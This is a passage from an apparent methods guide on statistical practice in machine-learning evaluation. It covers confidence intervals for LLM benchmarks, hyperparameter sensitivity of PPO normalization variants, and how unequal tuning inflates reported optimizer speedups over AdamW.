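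Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove answer noise. In a true-or-false test with evenly spread difficulty, a model at temperature 0 always gets a question right if its chance at temperature 1 was above 50%, and always gets it wrong otherwise. A drops to zero, but Q rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for one answer at temperature 1, but collecting more answers can no longer reduce it. The temperature also changes what the test measures. In the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, scores moved by up to 15 points as the temperature went from 0 to 1, and peak accuracy was higher at higher temperatures.

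### The objection to normal approximations

Miller's 95% intervals treat averages as normally distributed, an approximation justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this approximation fails on small tests. If a model answers all 30 questions correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval is 100% ± 0, which implies no uncertainty. If it answers 27 correctly, the interval runs from 79% to 101%.

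They recommend the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. For 27 correct answers out of 30, the Wilson interval runs from 74% to 97%. For 30 out of 30, it runs from 89% to 100%, and the Bayesian interval is almost the same.

In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of tests with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals and intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors also contained it too rarely on small tests. The Bayesian intervals did best, though the main simulations favoured them by drawing the true accuracies from the prior used to compute them. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the accuracies from a different distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal approximation.

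The objection is right for small tests, and following it takes no extra work. But at 100 questions, the flaw makes intervals only about 10% too narrow. In the worked case with 32 answers per question, ignoring the uncertainty from which questions were chosen makes them seven times too narrow. The Wilson formula doesn't fix that, because it assumes one right-or-wrong answer per question and would treat 960 answers to 30 questions as independent.

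### What published error bars cover

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers performed a statistical test, and gives examples of unclear labels on companies' error bars. Scale AI calls its bars a "range". Anthropic has labelled some of its own "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", without stating whether they show a standard error or a confidence interval. If this means that Anthropic resampled the answers to each problem but kept the problems fixed, the bars correspond to the 1.0 in the worked case, not the 7.4.

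Papers from 2026 don't follow one convention either. Gkountouras and colleagues report all three sources of error, but in separate appendices, and their main comparison lists averages without error bars. The Greek study gives the spread across training runs and the sampling error side by side, so readers can see which is larger.

These error bars all leave out variation caused by the evaluation set-up. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran one model on five computing clusters, its average AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points. Answer noise alone would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the highest and lowest of five such averages. Zhu and colleagues found differences of up to 3.9 points between versions of the AIME problems that handle diagrams differently. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, changing the order of the options or the position of the correct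 answer usually changed scores by more than 5 points. Some evaluation programs always put the correct answer first, and most models scored higher that way than when its position was random.

Tests in which a model works as an agent depend even more directly on the set-up, because the model runs programs during the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared set-ups with different amounts of computing resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, one such test. Scores differed by 6 points between the best- and worst-equipped set-ups (p < 0.01), and the gap between top models on public rankings is often smaller.

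## PPO normalization: testing robustness to hyperparameters

Researchers usually keep the hyperparameters fixed when they vary the seed, so a small spread across seeds can make a method look easy to tune even if nobody has tried other settings.

Training a method with different seeds at one hyperparameter setting gives estimates of the mean and standard deviation of its scores at that setting. Robustness to hyperparameters depends on how the mean changes from one setting to another, and the mean at one setting places no limit on what it could be at the others.

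The table gives invented mean accuracies for two methods whose runs have a standard deviation of 0.8 at every learning rate.

| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat method | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 90.6 |
| Peaked method | 62.0 | 84.0 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 10.0 |

With ten seeds at a learning rate of 0.1, both methods would score about the same, 91.2 ± 0.57 (95% confidence interval). A learning rate that differs from the best one by a factor of three lowers the score by at most 0.2 points with the flat method, but by 7 to 11 points with the peaked one.

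If the setting and the seed both vary at random, the variance of the scores has two parts:

variance of Y = variance of μ(h) across settings + average of σ(h)² across settings

If the five learning rates are equally likely, this is 0.05 + 0.64 for the flat method and 861 + 0.64 for the peaked one. By running several seeds at one learning rate, researchers can estimate the 0.64 but not the 0.05 or the 861. They may know from experience that a slightly different learning rate rarely matters, but that experience comes from other experiments and doesn't tell them how far from 0.1 they can safely go.

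### The claim that normalization makes tuning easier

Normalization means rescaling the numbers inside a training algorithm to a standard size. PPO trains two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts future reward. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation, and PPO makes actions with large advantages more likely. PPO also gives the agent a small bonus for varying its actions, weighted by a hyperparameter called the entropy coefficient.

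Suppose typical advantages are around 1 in one task and around 1,000 in another. A coefficient that makes the bonus a tenth the size of the advantages in the first task makes it a ten-thousandth of their size in the second, so the agent may stop exploring too early there. Dividing the advantages by their typical size should allow one coefficient to work in both tasks.

DreamerV3 relies on several techniques of this kind. It is an agent from Google DeepMind that learns a model of its environment and practises inside that model. It divides returns (total rewards) by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only if that distance is above 1, so that it doesn't magnify noise when rewards are rare. It also compresses large numbers with the function

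symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

which turns 1 into 0.7, 1,000 into 6.9 and a million into 13.8.

In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report that DreamerV3 matched or beat specialized, tuned algorithms on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. They used five seeds for most benchmarks and ten for Minecraft, where all ten agents found a diamond. Their curves show the mean with one standard deviation shaded.

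This is strong evidence that one setting can work on very different tasks, although the setting was not quite identical across them. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), the preprint of the same work, lists models with 12 million weights for robot control and 200 million for everything else. The replay ratio, the number of stored steps the agent trains on for each new step, ranged from 32 to 1,024 across benchmarks.

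The experiments don't show how DreamerV3 would perform at neighbouring settings, or how much it would gain from tuning on each task. Hafner and colleagues did vary model size and replay ratio on two tasks, and scores rose with both. They also removed the normalization techniques one at a time on 14 tasks and found that each was critical on some tasks. But a technique can raise the score at a given setting without widening the range of settings that work.

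*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether DreamerV3's techniques also help PPO, using 57 Atari games with three seeds each and 35 robot-control tasks with five. The highest possible scores in the Atari games range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, and researchers usually deal with this by clipping each reward to at most 1. With clipping, PPO did about equally well with and without the techniques. Without clipping, the techniques recovered most of the performance that clipping provides, and symlog contributed most. On the control tasks, where scores always lie between 0 and 1,000, no single technique improved PPO and some made it slightly worse.

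The techniques made PPO more robust to the scale of the rewards at one hyperparameter setting. Sullivan and colleagues tuned each technique by hand and ran an automatic search over three hyperparameters with all the techniques switched on. They found no improvement, so they went back to the default values. Their published results therefore don't compare the variants at other learning rates or entropy coefficients.

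### Over 4.3 million runs of PPO

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, made that comparison. They trained plain PPO and six variants, each with one kind of normalization:

- per-batch advantage normalization, which subtracts the mean advantage in each small batch and divides by the standard deviation
- percentile scaling, which divides advantages by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of returns
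- bounded percentile scaling, the form in DreamerV3, which never divides by less than a fixed minimum
- symlog applied to the values that the critic learns to predict
- standardized observations, which have a running mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1
- symlog applied to the observations.

They varied four hyperparameters: the actor's learning rate, the critic's learning rate, the entropy coefficient, and λ, which controls how far ahead the algorithm uses actual rewards before relying on the critic's prediction. Each took five values, giving 5⁴ = 625 settings. They ran each of seven algorithms with 200 seeds at every setting in five simulated-robot environments (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Swimmer and Walker2d), for a total of 4,375,000 runs. The simulator and the training both ran on graphics processors, so the study took about 4.5 processor-years, or roughly half a minute per run.

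The score of a run was its average return over all of training. To make environments comparable, Adkins and colleagues averaged the runs at each setting and calculated

normalized score = (average − 5th percentile) / (95th percentile − 5th percentile)

with percentiles taken from all the results in that environment. They define hyperparameter sensitivity as the difference between two averages:

sensitivity = average over environments of the best score in each − best average score of any single setting

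The first term is the performance a user gets by tuning for each environment separately, and the second is the performance of the best shared setting. The table shows this calculation for three invented methods, each with three settings, in two environments.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in environment 1 | 0.90, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |
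| Scores in environment 2 | 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 |
| Tuned per environment | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Best shared setting | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all settings | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.33 |

A scores highest when tuned separately for each environment, so it wins a benchmark that allows this. But its best shared setting averages only (0.90 + 0.30)/2 = 0.60, so its sensitivity is 0.30. B is more robust than A because its score doesn't drop when both environments share a setting.

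C has a sensitivity of zero because the same setting is best in both environments, even though it fails at the other two settings. The metric suits a user who can look up a recommended setting and wants to know whether it will work in a new environment. It is of little use to a user who has to guess the setting, and who would do best with B. The word "robustness" is used for both cases. The peaked method at the start of this section could also have a sensitivity of zero, if its peak were at 0.1 in every environment.

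An algorithm that performs equally badly everywhere also has a sensitivity of zero, so Adkins and colleagues plot sensitivity against the score with per-environment tuning, using plain PPO as the reference point. Subtracting sensitivity from the tuned score gives the score of the best shared setting, so the plot also shows whether a variant helps users who don't tune for each environment.

### Higher scores and higher sensitivity

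The table shows how each variant compared with plain PPO. The last column follows from the other two.

| Variant | Score tuned per environment | Sensitivity | Best shared setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-batch advantage normalization | higher | higher, by less than the score | better |
| Percentile scaling | higher | higher, by more than the score | worse |
| Bounded percentile scaling | higher | higher, by more than the score | worse |
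| Symlog on the critic's targets | lower | perhaps slightly higher | worse |
| Standardized or symlog observations | about the same | perhaps slightly lower | unclear |

All three kinds of advantage normalization raised both performance and sensitivity to hyperparameters, and no variant clearly improved performance while reducing sensitivity. At least in these environments, this contradicts the view that normalization raises scores by making an algorithm easier to tune. But higher sensitivity doesn't always hurt users who keep one setting for all environments. Per-batch normalization gained more than plain PPO from tuning for each environment, and its best shared setting also performed better. Percentile scaling helps only users who tune for each environment.

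The average gains also hide differences between environments. At the best settings that Adkins and colleagues list, plain PPO averaged a return of 761 on Walker2d, compared with 825 to 847 for the three advantage-normalized variants. On Ant, plain PPO did better, averaging 39.0 compared with 34.6 to 37.0 for the variants.

The same list suggests that the argument about the entropy coefficient was partly right. For plain PPO, the best coefficient ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 depending on the environment. With each of the three kinds of advantage normalization, it stayed between 0.001 and 0.01. But with both kinds of percentile scaling, the best learning rate for the actor ranged from 0.00001 to 0.01, compared with 0.00001 to 0.0001 for plain PPO. Normalization may therefore have made one hyperparameter easier to choose and another harder. This is only weak evidence, because the most extreme values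 each come from one environment, and the best value alone doesn't show how much worse other values perform.

### How many hyperparameters need tuning

Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even though one needs a single hyperparameter tuned and the other needs a dozen. Adkins and colleagues therefore add a second metric, effective hyperparameter dimensionality. It is the smallest number of hyperparameters that a user has to tune for each environment, leaving the rest at the best shared setting, to reach 95% of the fully tuned score.

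Suppose an algorithm scores 0.60 with the best shared setting and 0.90 with full tuning, so the target is 0.855. If adjusting only the learning rate gives 0.80, adjusting only λ gives 0.70, and adjusting both gives 0.87, the effective dimensionality is 2. Once the grid is complete, calculating the effective dimensionality requires no new runs, and with four hyperparameters there are only 16 subsets to check.

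Percentile scaling required tuning more hyperparameters to reach the target. When few hyperparameters were tuned, bounded percentile scaling did better than the unbounded form, although the two were close together on the plot of performance against sensitivity. The ranking of plain PPO and percentile scaling also changed with the number of hyperparameters tuned, so tuning only one learning rate can give a different winner from tuning all the hyperparameters.

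If a user could tune just one hyperparameter for each environment, the best choice was λ for plain PPO and the critic's learning rate for both forms of percentile scaling. If the user could tune three, the best set included the entropy coefficient for plain PPO but not for either form of percentile scaling. This fits the pattern in the best settings.

### What the grid and the environments leave open

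Adkins and colleagues count 24 hyperparameters in PPO, 25 in Rainbow and 41 in DreamerV3, excluding those that set the size and shape of the networks. Their grid covers four of PPO's 24. Some selection is unavoidable, because a full grid with five values for each hyperparameter would have about 6 × 10¹⁶ settings. The sensitivity they measured therefore applies only to those four.

The grid is also coarse. Neighbouring learning rates differ by a factor of ten, and the rates that Sullivan and colleagues and Hafner and colleagues used for PPO, 0.00025 and 0.0003, fall between two grid points. Both teams set λ to 0.95, above the grid's highest value of 0.9. Of the 35 best settings listed for the seven algorithms in the five environments, 19 have λ = 0.9, whereas an even spread would give 7. Some of the algorithms might therefore do better at values missing from the grid, and it is hard to predict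 how that would change their sensitivities.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* checks for this problem by comparing how often a hyperparameter was near the edge of its search range in the best tenth of trials and in all trials. The median difference was 0.1 percentage points, so the ranges were probably wide enough.

All five environments reward simulated robots for moving, and Adkins and colleagues point out that these rewards may vary too little in size for symlog to be useful. That would explain why symlog lowered scores here but helped in the Atari games without reward clipping. Leaving out any one environment shifted the results but rarely changed how a variant compared with plain PPO. This check doesn't cover other kinds of environment, and Adkins and colleagues limit their claims to the five they tested. They also warn that someone could make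 an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy environments where every setting works.

The normalization determines how much each environment counts. If different reference scores halved all the scores in environment 2 of the example, method A's sensitivity would fall from 0.30 to 0.15. The 5th and 95th percentiles also depend on which algorithms and settings a study includes, so sensitivities from two studies are not directly comparable.

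Some runs diverged, meaning their numbers grew out of control. Adkins and colleagues dropped a setting if an algorithm diverged there in more than 10% of runs, and otherwise averaged the runs that had not diverged. This keeps a few diverged runs from dominating the results, but it removes evidence about robustness. A setting where 9% of runs diverge can look as good as one where none do. The rule also doesn't penalize an algorithm that diverges at half of the settings if the other half includes good ones. A study of how safely users can guess a setting would have to count these failures, just as a study of run-to-run reliability has to count failed seeds.

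The choice of score also matters. When Adkins and colleagues used the return at the end of training instead of the average over training, the results were so noisy that the algorithms were difficult to place.

### One hyperparameter at a time

Few researchers can run a grid of this size. The usual alternative is a sensitivity curve, which shows the score at several values of one hyperparameter while the others stay fixed. In a typical example, *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026), a paper on adding physical knowledge to robot training, varies each of three hyperparameters over six values while keeping the other two at their best values. It does this in four environments with five seeds. That takes at most 18 settings per environment, while a full grid would take 216.

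Varying one hyperparameter at a time saves computation, but the resulting curves cannot show how hyperparameters interact. Suppose a method scores 0.90 at its defaults, 0.85 if either the learning rate or the batch size is doubled, and 0.20 if both are. The two sensitivity curves would show scores between 0.85 and 0.90, so the method would look robust. The curves also describe a method that someone has already tuned, because the other hyperparameters are held at their best values.

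Sensitivity curves can still uncover problems. *PhGPO* (2026), which trains language models to plan long sequences of tool use, varies eight hyperparameters one at a time with three seeds each and finds that only a narrow range of learning rates works well.

Varying hyperparameters can support a limited claim of robustness. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a method for combining several rewards when training a language model on mathematics. Changing four hyperparameters one at a time gave average accuracies from 54.45% to 60.72%. The best competing method scored 51.15%, and the paper concludes that the new method does not rely on narrow tuning.

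That is fair for these changes on this model and task, since the method stayed ahead throughout. But its lead varied from 3.3 to 9.6 points, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the setting. Most of the variation came from AIME, where accuracy ranged from 20% to 32%, and some of that may be noise.

### Random draws from a range of settings

Another design samples all the hyperparameters together at random from a stated range. The sample can include bad combinations, and the results estimate how the method performs for someone who picks a setting from that range without tuning.

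Steckelmacher, Plisnier and colleagues (2019), in *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Critics*, used it to test their own algorithm, BDPI. They ran each of six algorithms at more than 2,000 random settings on one task, landing a simulated spacecraft. They then compared pairs of settings a and b:

S = Σ w(a, b) × |score of a − score of b| / Σ w(a, b)

The weight w is 1 divided by the distance between the two settings, so a large difference between near neighbours counts most. A lower S means lower sensitivity. A version of DQN had the lowest S, 930, followed by BDPI with 1,167, ordinary DQN with 1,326, PPO with 2,452 and ACKTR with 5,815.

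The version of DQN was the most robust by this measure, but Steckelmacher and colleagues found that the DQN algorithms had low sensitivity because they did equally badly at every setting. More than 35% of BDPI's settings beat the best setting of any other algorithm. That is better evidence for BDPI than its value of S, though it comes from a single task and BDPI's designers chose the hyperparameter ranges.

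The measure also includes seed noise. With only one run per setting, two runs of a method whose expected score is the same at every setting would still differ by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, so S would not be zero.

A recent application shows how much the choice of range matters. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues, 2026) compares SAC with six variants that train the critic differently. Some variants learn advantages directly. SAC's decisions depend only on the differences in predicted reward between actions, which can be small compared with the total, so learning these differences might make the algorithm less sensitive to its hyperparameters.

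The study included about 27,000 runs on 14 tasks, with hyperparameters chosen by Sobol sampling, which spreads them more evenly than random sampling. Learning the advantages improved neither scores nor robustness. Training the critic on several steps of stored experience at once did raise scores, most clearly in continuous control.

Kleuker and colleagues centred the search range on a setting they had tuned for ordinary SAC, and they tuned none of the variants beforehand. This favours SAC, which makes the improvement from stored experience more convincing. But the advantage-learning variants might look more robust in a range centred on their own best settings.

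### One shared setting, chosen cheaply

The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark, from Patterson and colleagues, tests whether an algorithm has one setting that works everywhere. It has four steps:

1. Run every setting a few times in every environment, for example three times.
2. Replace each score with the share of all scores in that environment that are lower.
3. Choose the setting with the highest average across environments.
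4. Run that setting many more times with new seeds and report only those results.

This measures the second term in the sensitivity formula, the best score with hyperparameters shared across environments, but not how much tuning each environment separately would add. It needs few tuning runs per environment because the average score across environments is less noisy than the score in any single environment.

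To test the procedure, Patterson and colleagues ran four algorithms 250 times at every setting in six small environments, then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing from these runs. With conventional tuning in each environment and three runs per setting, the ranking of the algorithms was wrong in 54% of the simulated papers on Cliff World and 47% on Acrobot. With 30 runs, the error rate on Acrobot was still 22%. The new procedure, with three runs per setting for tuning and 250 for the final evaluation, produced the correct overall ranking in all 10,000 simulations.

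The comparison somewhat favors the new procedure, because an overall ranking is easier to get right than a ranking in each environment. Patterson and colleagues acknowledge that three tuning runs are too few for conclusions about single environments. Still, their procedure needed less computing time. It took 1,762 processor-hours, including about 1,100 for the final runs, while conventional tuning with ten runs per setting took 2,208.

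One neural-network algorithm looked dependable when tuned for each environment, but with its best shared setting it did worse than random actions on Cliff World and Lunar Lander. Choosing the shared setting on two randomly picked environments and applying it to all six gave unreliable rankings of the algorithms, which varied widely with the choice of the two even with 100 tuning runs per setting. Atari researchers have long used a similar method, tuning on five of 57 games.

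The final runs with new seeds matter for any measure of sensitivity, because the best of many noisy averages is too high, as it was for SUNRISE. Suppose a method has a true score of 0.70 at all 25 settings in all five environments, so its true sensitivity is zero, and the standard deviation across seeds is 0.10. With three runs per setting, the best score in each environment will on average be 0.11 too high. The best shared score will be only 0.05 too high, because averaging over five environments removes some of the noise. The method will therefore appear to have a sensitivity of 0.06. With the 200 runs that Adkins and colleagues used, the apparent sensitivity falls below 0.01. A smaller study can remove the bias by rerunning the chosen settings with new seeds and calculating the sensitivity from those runs alone.

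### What a small budget can show

A researcher who has enough compute for 20 runs of a method often uses them all on different seeds at the default setting. The researcher needs those runs to compare means at that setting or to measure run-to-run reliability. To support a claim about hyperparameters, the researcher could instead draw 20 settings from a stated range and run each once with a new seed. If no run fails, the formula for failed runs gives a 95% upper limit of 14% for the share of failures across that range of settings and seeds.

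Researchers should test the baseline in the same way. A method that loses five points at a typical random setting is still more robust than a baseline that loses fifteen. The two methods can use the same 20 draws for any hyperparameters they share. For the others, the researcher has to choose ranges that are equally wide in practice, such as a factor of ten on each side of the recommended value, and report them. Using a narrower range for the method than for the baseline would make the method look more robust by comparison than it is.

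Even fewer runs can be informative if only one hyperparameter is in doubt. Three runs at each of two settings are enough to detect a drop of about 3.1 standard deviations 80% of the time, which is 2.5 points if the standard deviation is 0.8. For the peaked method in the first table, three runs at a learning rate of 0.1 and three at 0.3 would almost certainly reveal the 11-point loss. For the flat method, the same runs would show a difference near zero, with an interval of about ±1.8 points. That would support a claim that the method is robust to within about two points between those two learning rates on the task tested.

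## Training optimizers: the effect of unequal tuning

A method that depends on its settings does badly if nobody has searched for good ones. Researchers who propose a new method usually spend longer tuning it than tuning the baseline, so the improvement they report partly reflects the extra tuning. Language-model training is a clear case because many teams have claimed to beat the same baseline.

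That baseline is AdamW, an optimizer. An optimizer is the part of a training algorithm that decides how to change the weights. For each batch, the program calculates the gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight increased slightly. The simplest optimizer moves every weight against its gradient, in proportion to the learning rate. This works poorly in language models, where gradients in some parts of the network are much larger than in others. AdamW adapts the step to each weight. As Ranganath (2026) explains in *Navigating LLM Valley*, it keeps a running average m of each weight's gradients and another, v, of their squares. Leaving out a correction for early training, it changes a weight w to

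(1 − ηλ) × w − η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Dividing by √v makes the steps similar in size for weights with large and small gradients. AdamW has worked well across many language models, so researchers compare most new optimizers with it.

### Bias that more seeds cannot remove

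Call the amount by which a method falls short of its own best setting its shortfall. Then

observed gap = true gap + (baseline's shortfall − new method's shortfall) + noise

Averaging over more seeds reduces the noise in a comparison of optimizers, but not the effect of unequal tuning. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) used AdamW to train a language model with 130 million weights. Its loss was 3.529 at a learning rate of 0.008, the best they tried, and 3.550 at half that rate.

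Suppose a new optimizer is exactly as good as AdamW, but its developers tune it well and run AdamW at half its best learning rate. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.005, five runs of each give an advantage of 0.021 ± 0.007, and 100 runs of each give 0.021 ± 0.001, even though the true advantage is zero.

Researchers have found this bias in several fields. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic and colleagues, 2017) compared generative adversarial networks, which learn to make images by trying to fool a second network. With enough tuning and restarts, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat an early version. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis and colleagues, 2017) reported that, after automatic tuning, the LSTM, a language-model design from the 1990s, outperformed newer designs.

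Choi and colleagues (2019) concluded in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* that the range of settings searched may be the most important reason for published rankings of optimizers. For example, when ε in the AdamW formula is much larger than √v, the step is nearly proportional to m, as it is in the older optimizer momentum. AdamW and similar optimizers should therefore never do noticeably worse than momentum if the search includes ε. Researchers who find otherwise have probably searched too narrow a range.

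### Claimed and measured speedups

Papers on new optimizers have mostly claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. Wen and colleagues checked such claims for ten alternatives in a study they revised in October 2026. They measured speedup by the number of training tokens needed to reach the same loss. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens and another optimizer needs 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4.

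They trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb known as the Chinchilla ratio, and also two, four and eight times that amount. In a few cases they used 16 times as much.

The tuning had three phases:

1. For each optimizer, they tried every value of one hyperparameter while holding the others fixed, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They went through all the hyperparameters repeatedly until nothing helped, in six combinations of model size and amount of text.
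2. In six more combinations, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted.
3. They fitted formulas to the best values and used them to choose settings for the largest model. For AdamW they checked the prediction with a full search at that size, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

One of these searches shows how much a baseline can gain from tuning. AdamW's loss on the 300-million-weight model started at 3.298. Raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training lowered it to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263. Judging by how AdamW's loss falls with more text, the drop from 3.298 to 3.263 is about what it would gain from training on 1.2 times as many tokens. A rival no better than the tuned AdamW would therefore have looked about 1.2 times as fast as the starting version.

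The learning rate can matter even more. Several papers used a recipe from GPT-3 with a learning rate of 0.0006. For a model with about 100 million weights, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, which is enough to account for all of a claimed speedup of 2. If tuning makes AdamW 1.5 times as fast, a claimed speedup of 2 over the untuned version falls to 2/1.5 = 1.33.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Speedup over tuned AdamW | Difference in the original comparison |
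|---|---|---|---|
| Sophia | 2 | little or none below 0.5 billion weights | AdamW's learning rate was below 0.0006, and the program did not fully shuffle the data |
| MARS | 2 | below 1.2 on average | similar AdamW baseline to Sophia's |
| Muon | 2 | up to 1.4, falling to 1.1 | AdamW's learning rate was 0.0008 to 0.0009 |
| Soap | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.3 at 300 and 520 million weights | the authors tuned AdamW separately |

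The first version of the MARS paper already showed that AdamW performed much better with a learning rate of 0.003. The claim for Soap, which was based on a comparison with a tuned baseline, came closest to the new measurements.

The fastest optimizers, including Muon and Soap, treat a layer's weights as a matrix instead of adjusting each weight separately. Their speedup over AdamW fell from about 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. The next table gives the losses of the largest models. The speedups come from fitting a curve to the four AdamW losses.

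| Tokens per weight | AdamW | Muon | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.905 | 2.886 | 1.18 |
| 40 | 2.836 | 2.827 | 1.12 |
| 80 | 2.787 | 2.780 | 1.13 |
| 160 | 2.752 | 2.748 | 1.10 |

In the last row, the speedup depends on a difference of 0.004 in loss between two single runs, only slightly more than the 0.003 that the researchers ignored during tuning. Muon's lead in all four rows is better evidence than its lead in any one row. The lead made no visible difference to what the models could do, since the AdamW model from the last row averaged 67.15% on ten benchmarks and the Muon model averaged 66.98%.

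Such small differences matter because loss falls very slowly as computation increases. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the computation needed. A slightly mistuned baseline can therefore create a large apparent speedup.

### Why the same settings are not a fair test

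Giving both optimizers the same settings looks fair, but a learning rate of 0.008 means something different to each. Lion, one of the ten alternatives, moves every weight by exactly the learning rate at each step, apart from weight decay. AdamW usually moves it less, because positive and negative gradients partly cancel in m but not in v. If the gradients are pure noise, a formula from Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, gives a typical AdamW step of

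√((1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9)) ≈ 0.23

times the learning rate, where 0.9 is the usual constant for averaging the gradients. Lion's steps are then more than four times as long. In the 2025 experiments, Lion's loss on the smallest model was 3.55 at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but 7.83 at AdamW's best rate of 0.008, so it had learned very little. The best weight decay also differed, at about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

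Researchers still test optimizers with settings that were tuned for a different one. *Muon in Vision Transformers* (2026) keeps an image-training program's settings and changes only the optimizer, so that any difference in results can be attributed to the optimizer. But the learning rates had been tuned for AdamW, so the paper describes its results as a lower bound on Muon's potential. The results are useful to someone who wants to switch optimizers without retuning, but they don't compare the two optimizers at their best.

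Unequal tuning can also put a new optimizer at a disadvantage. *The Newton-Muon Optimizer* (2026) tests a modified version of Muon in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had tuned the later record-setting programs heavily for the original Muon, so the paper treats an early record as the most direct comparison.

### Was Muon undertuned at larger sizes?

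Qiu and colleagues suspect that the new optimizers' advantage seemed to shrink in larger models because the optimizers were poorly tuned at those sizes. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million weights, then used theory and experiments to work out how the settings should change with model size. The best weight decay, for example, was roughly proportional to 1/width, where width is the number of values that each layer passes on. With these rules, Muon, Soap and a related optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. With the same settings at every size, the advantage quickly vanished. With a scaling rule that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at the largest size.

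The tables from Wen and colleagues give this some support. For models with 1.2 billion weights trained on 20 tokens per weight, they list only two learning rates for Muon. The higher one did better, so the best rate may be higher still. Muon's weight decay was 0.1 in every run listed for that size.

But the two studies differ in other ways. Qiu and colleagues' main comparison used 20 tokens per weight, the ratio at which Muon's lead is largest in the table above. It also did not count the optimizer's own computation. They used smaller batches too, although they expect smaller batches to reduce the advantage of Muon and similar optimizers. For their larger models, they checked that halving or doubling the learning rate or weight decay did not improve the results. The fall to 1.1 is therefore well documented for one way of choosing settings, but it may not be a property of the optimizers themselves.

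Extrapolating the decline is riskier. Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights and 20 tokens per weight, but their fitted formulas put the two losses only about 0.002 apart. That gap is smaller than the typical error of either formula (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon).

The 2026 sequel proposes Hyperball, an addition to existing optimizers that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant. At 1.2 billion weights, Wen and colleagues measured a 20 to 30% speedup over AdamW for Muon with Hyperball and about 10% for ordinary Muon. When they changed the model's width or depth, the best learning rate shifted by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball and 2 to 4 without it, which would leave less to retune. They also report a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's for a model with 8 billion weights, but they chose both runs' hyperparameters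 by hand, so unequal tuning could explain part of that gap.

### The best score for a given tuning budget

A method's score after tuning depends on how many settings its user can try. *Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposes reporting the expected best score for every tuning budget. If F(x) is the share of settings that score x or less, the chance that the best of k randomly drawn settings scores x or less is F(x)ᵏ. The expected best score is the mean of that distribution, and researchers can estimate it for many values of k from one random search.

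Suppose half of an easy method's settings give an accuracy of 88% and the other half give 90%. A demanding method gives 92% at a tenth of its settings and 80% at the rest. The expected best scores are

easy method: 90 − 2 × 0.5ᵏ

demanding method: 92 − 12 × 0.9ᵏ

| Settings tried | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy method | 89.0 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Demanding method | 81.2 | 84.9 | 87.8 | 90.5 | 91.9 |

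The methods' ranking reverses at about 17 settings. An author who tried 50 could truthfully report that the demanding method is better by two points, but a user who can try only five should expect to lose five points by adopting it. Dodge and colleagues found such a reversal on film reviews, where a simple logistic regression outperformed a neural network when up to about ten settings were tried.

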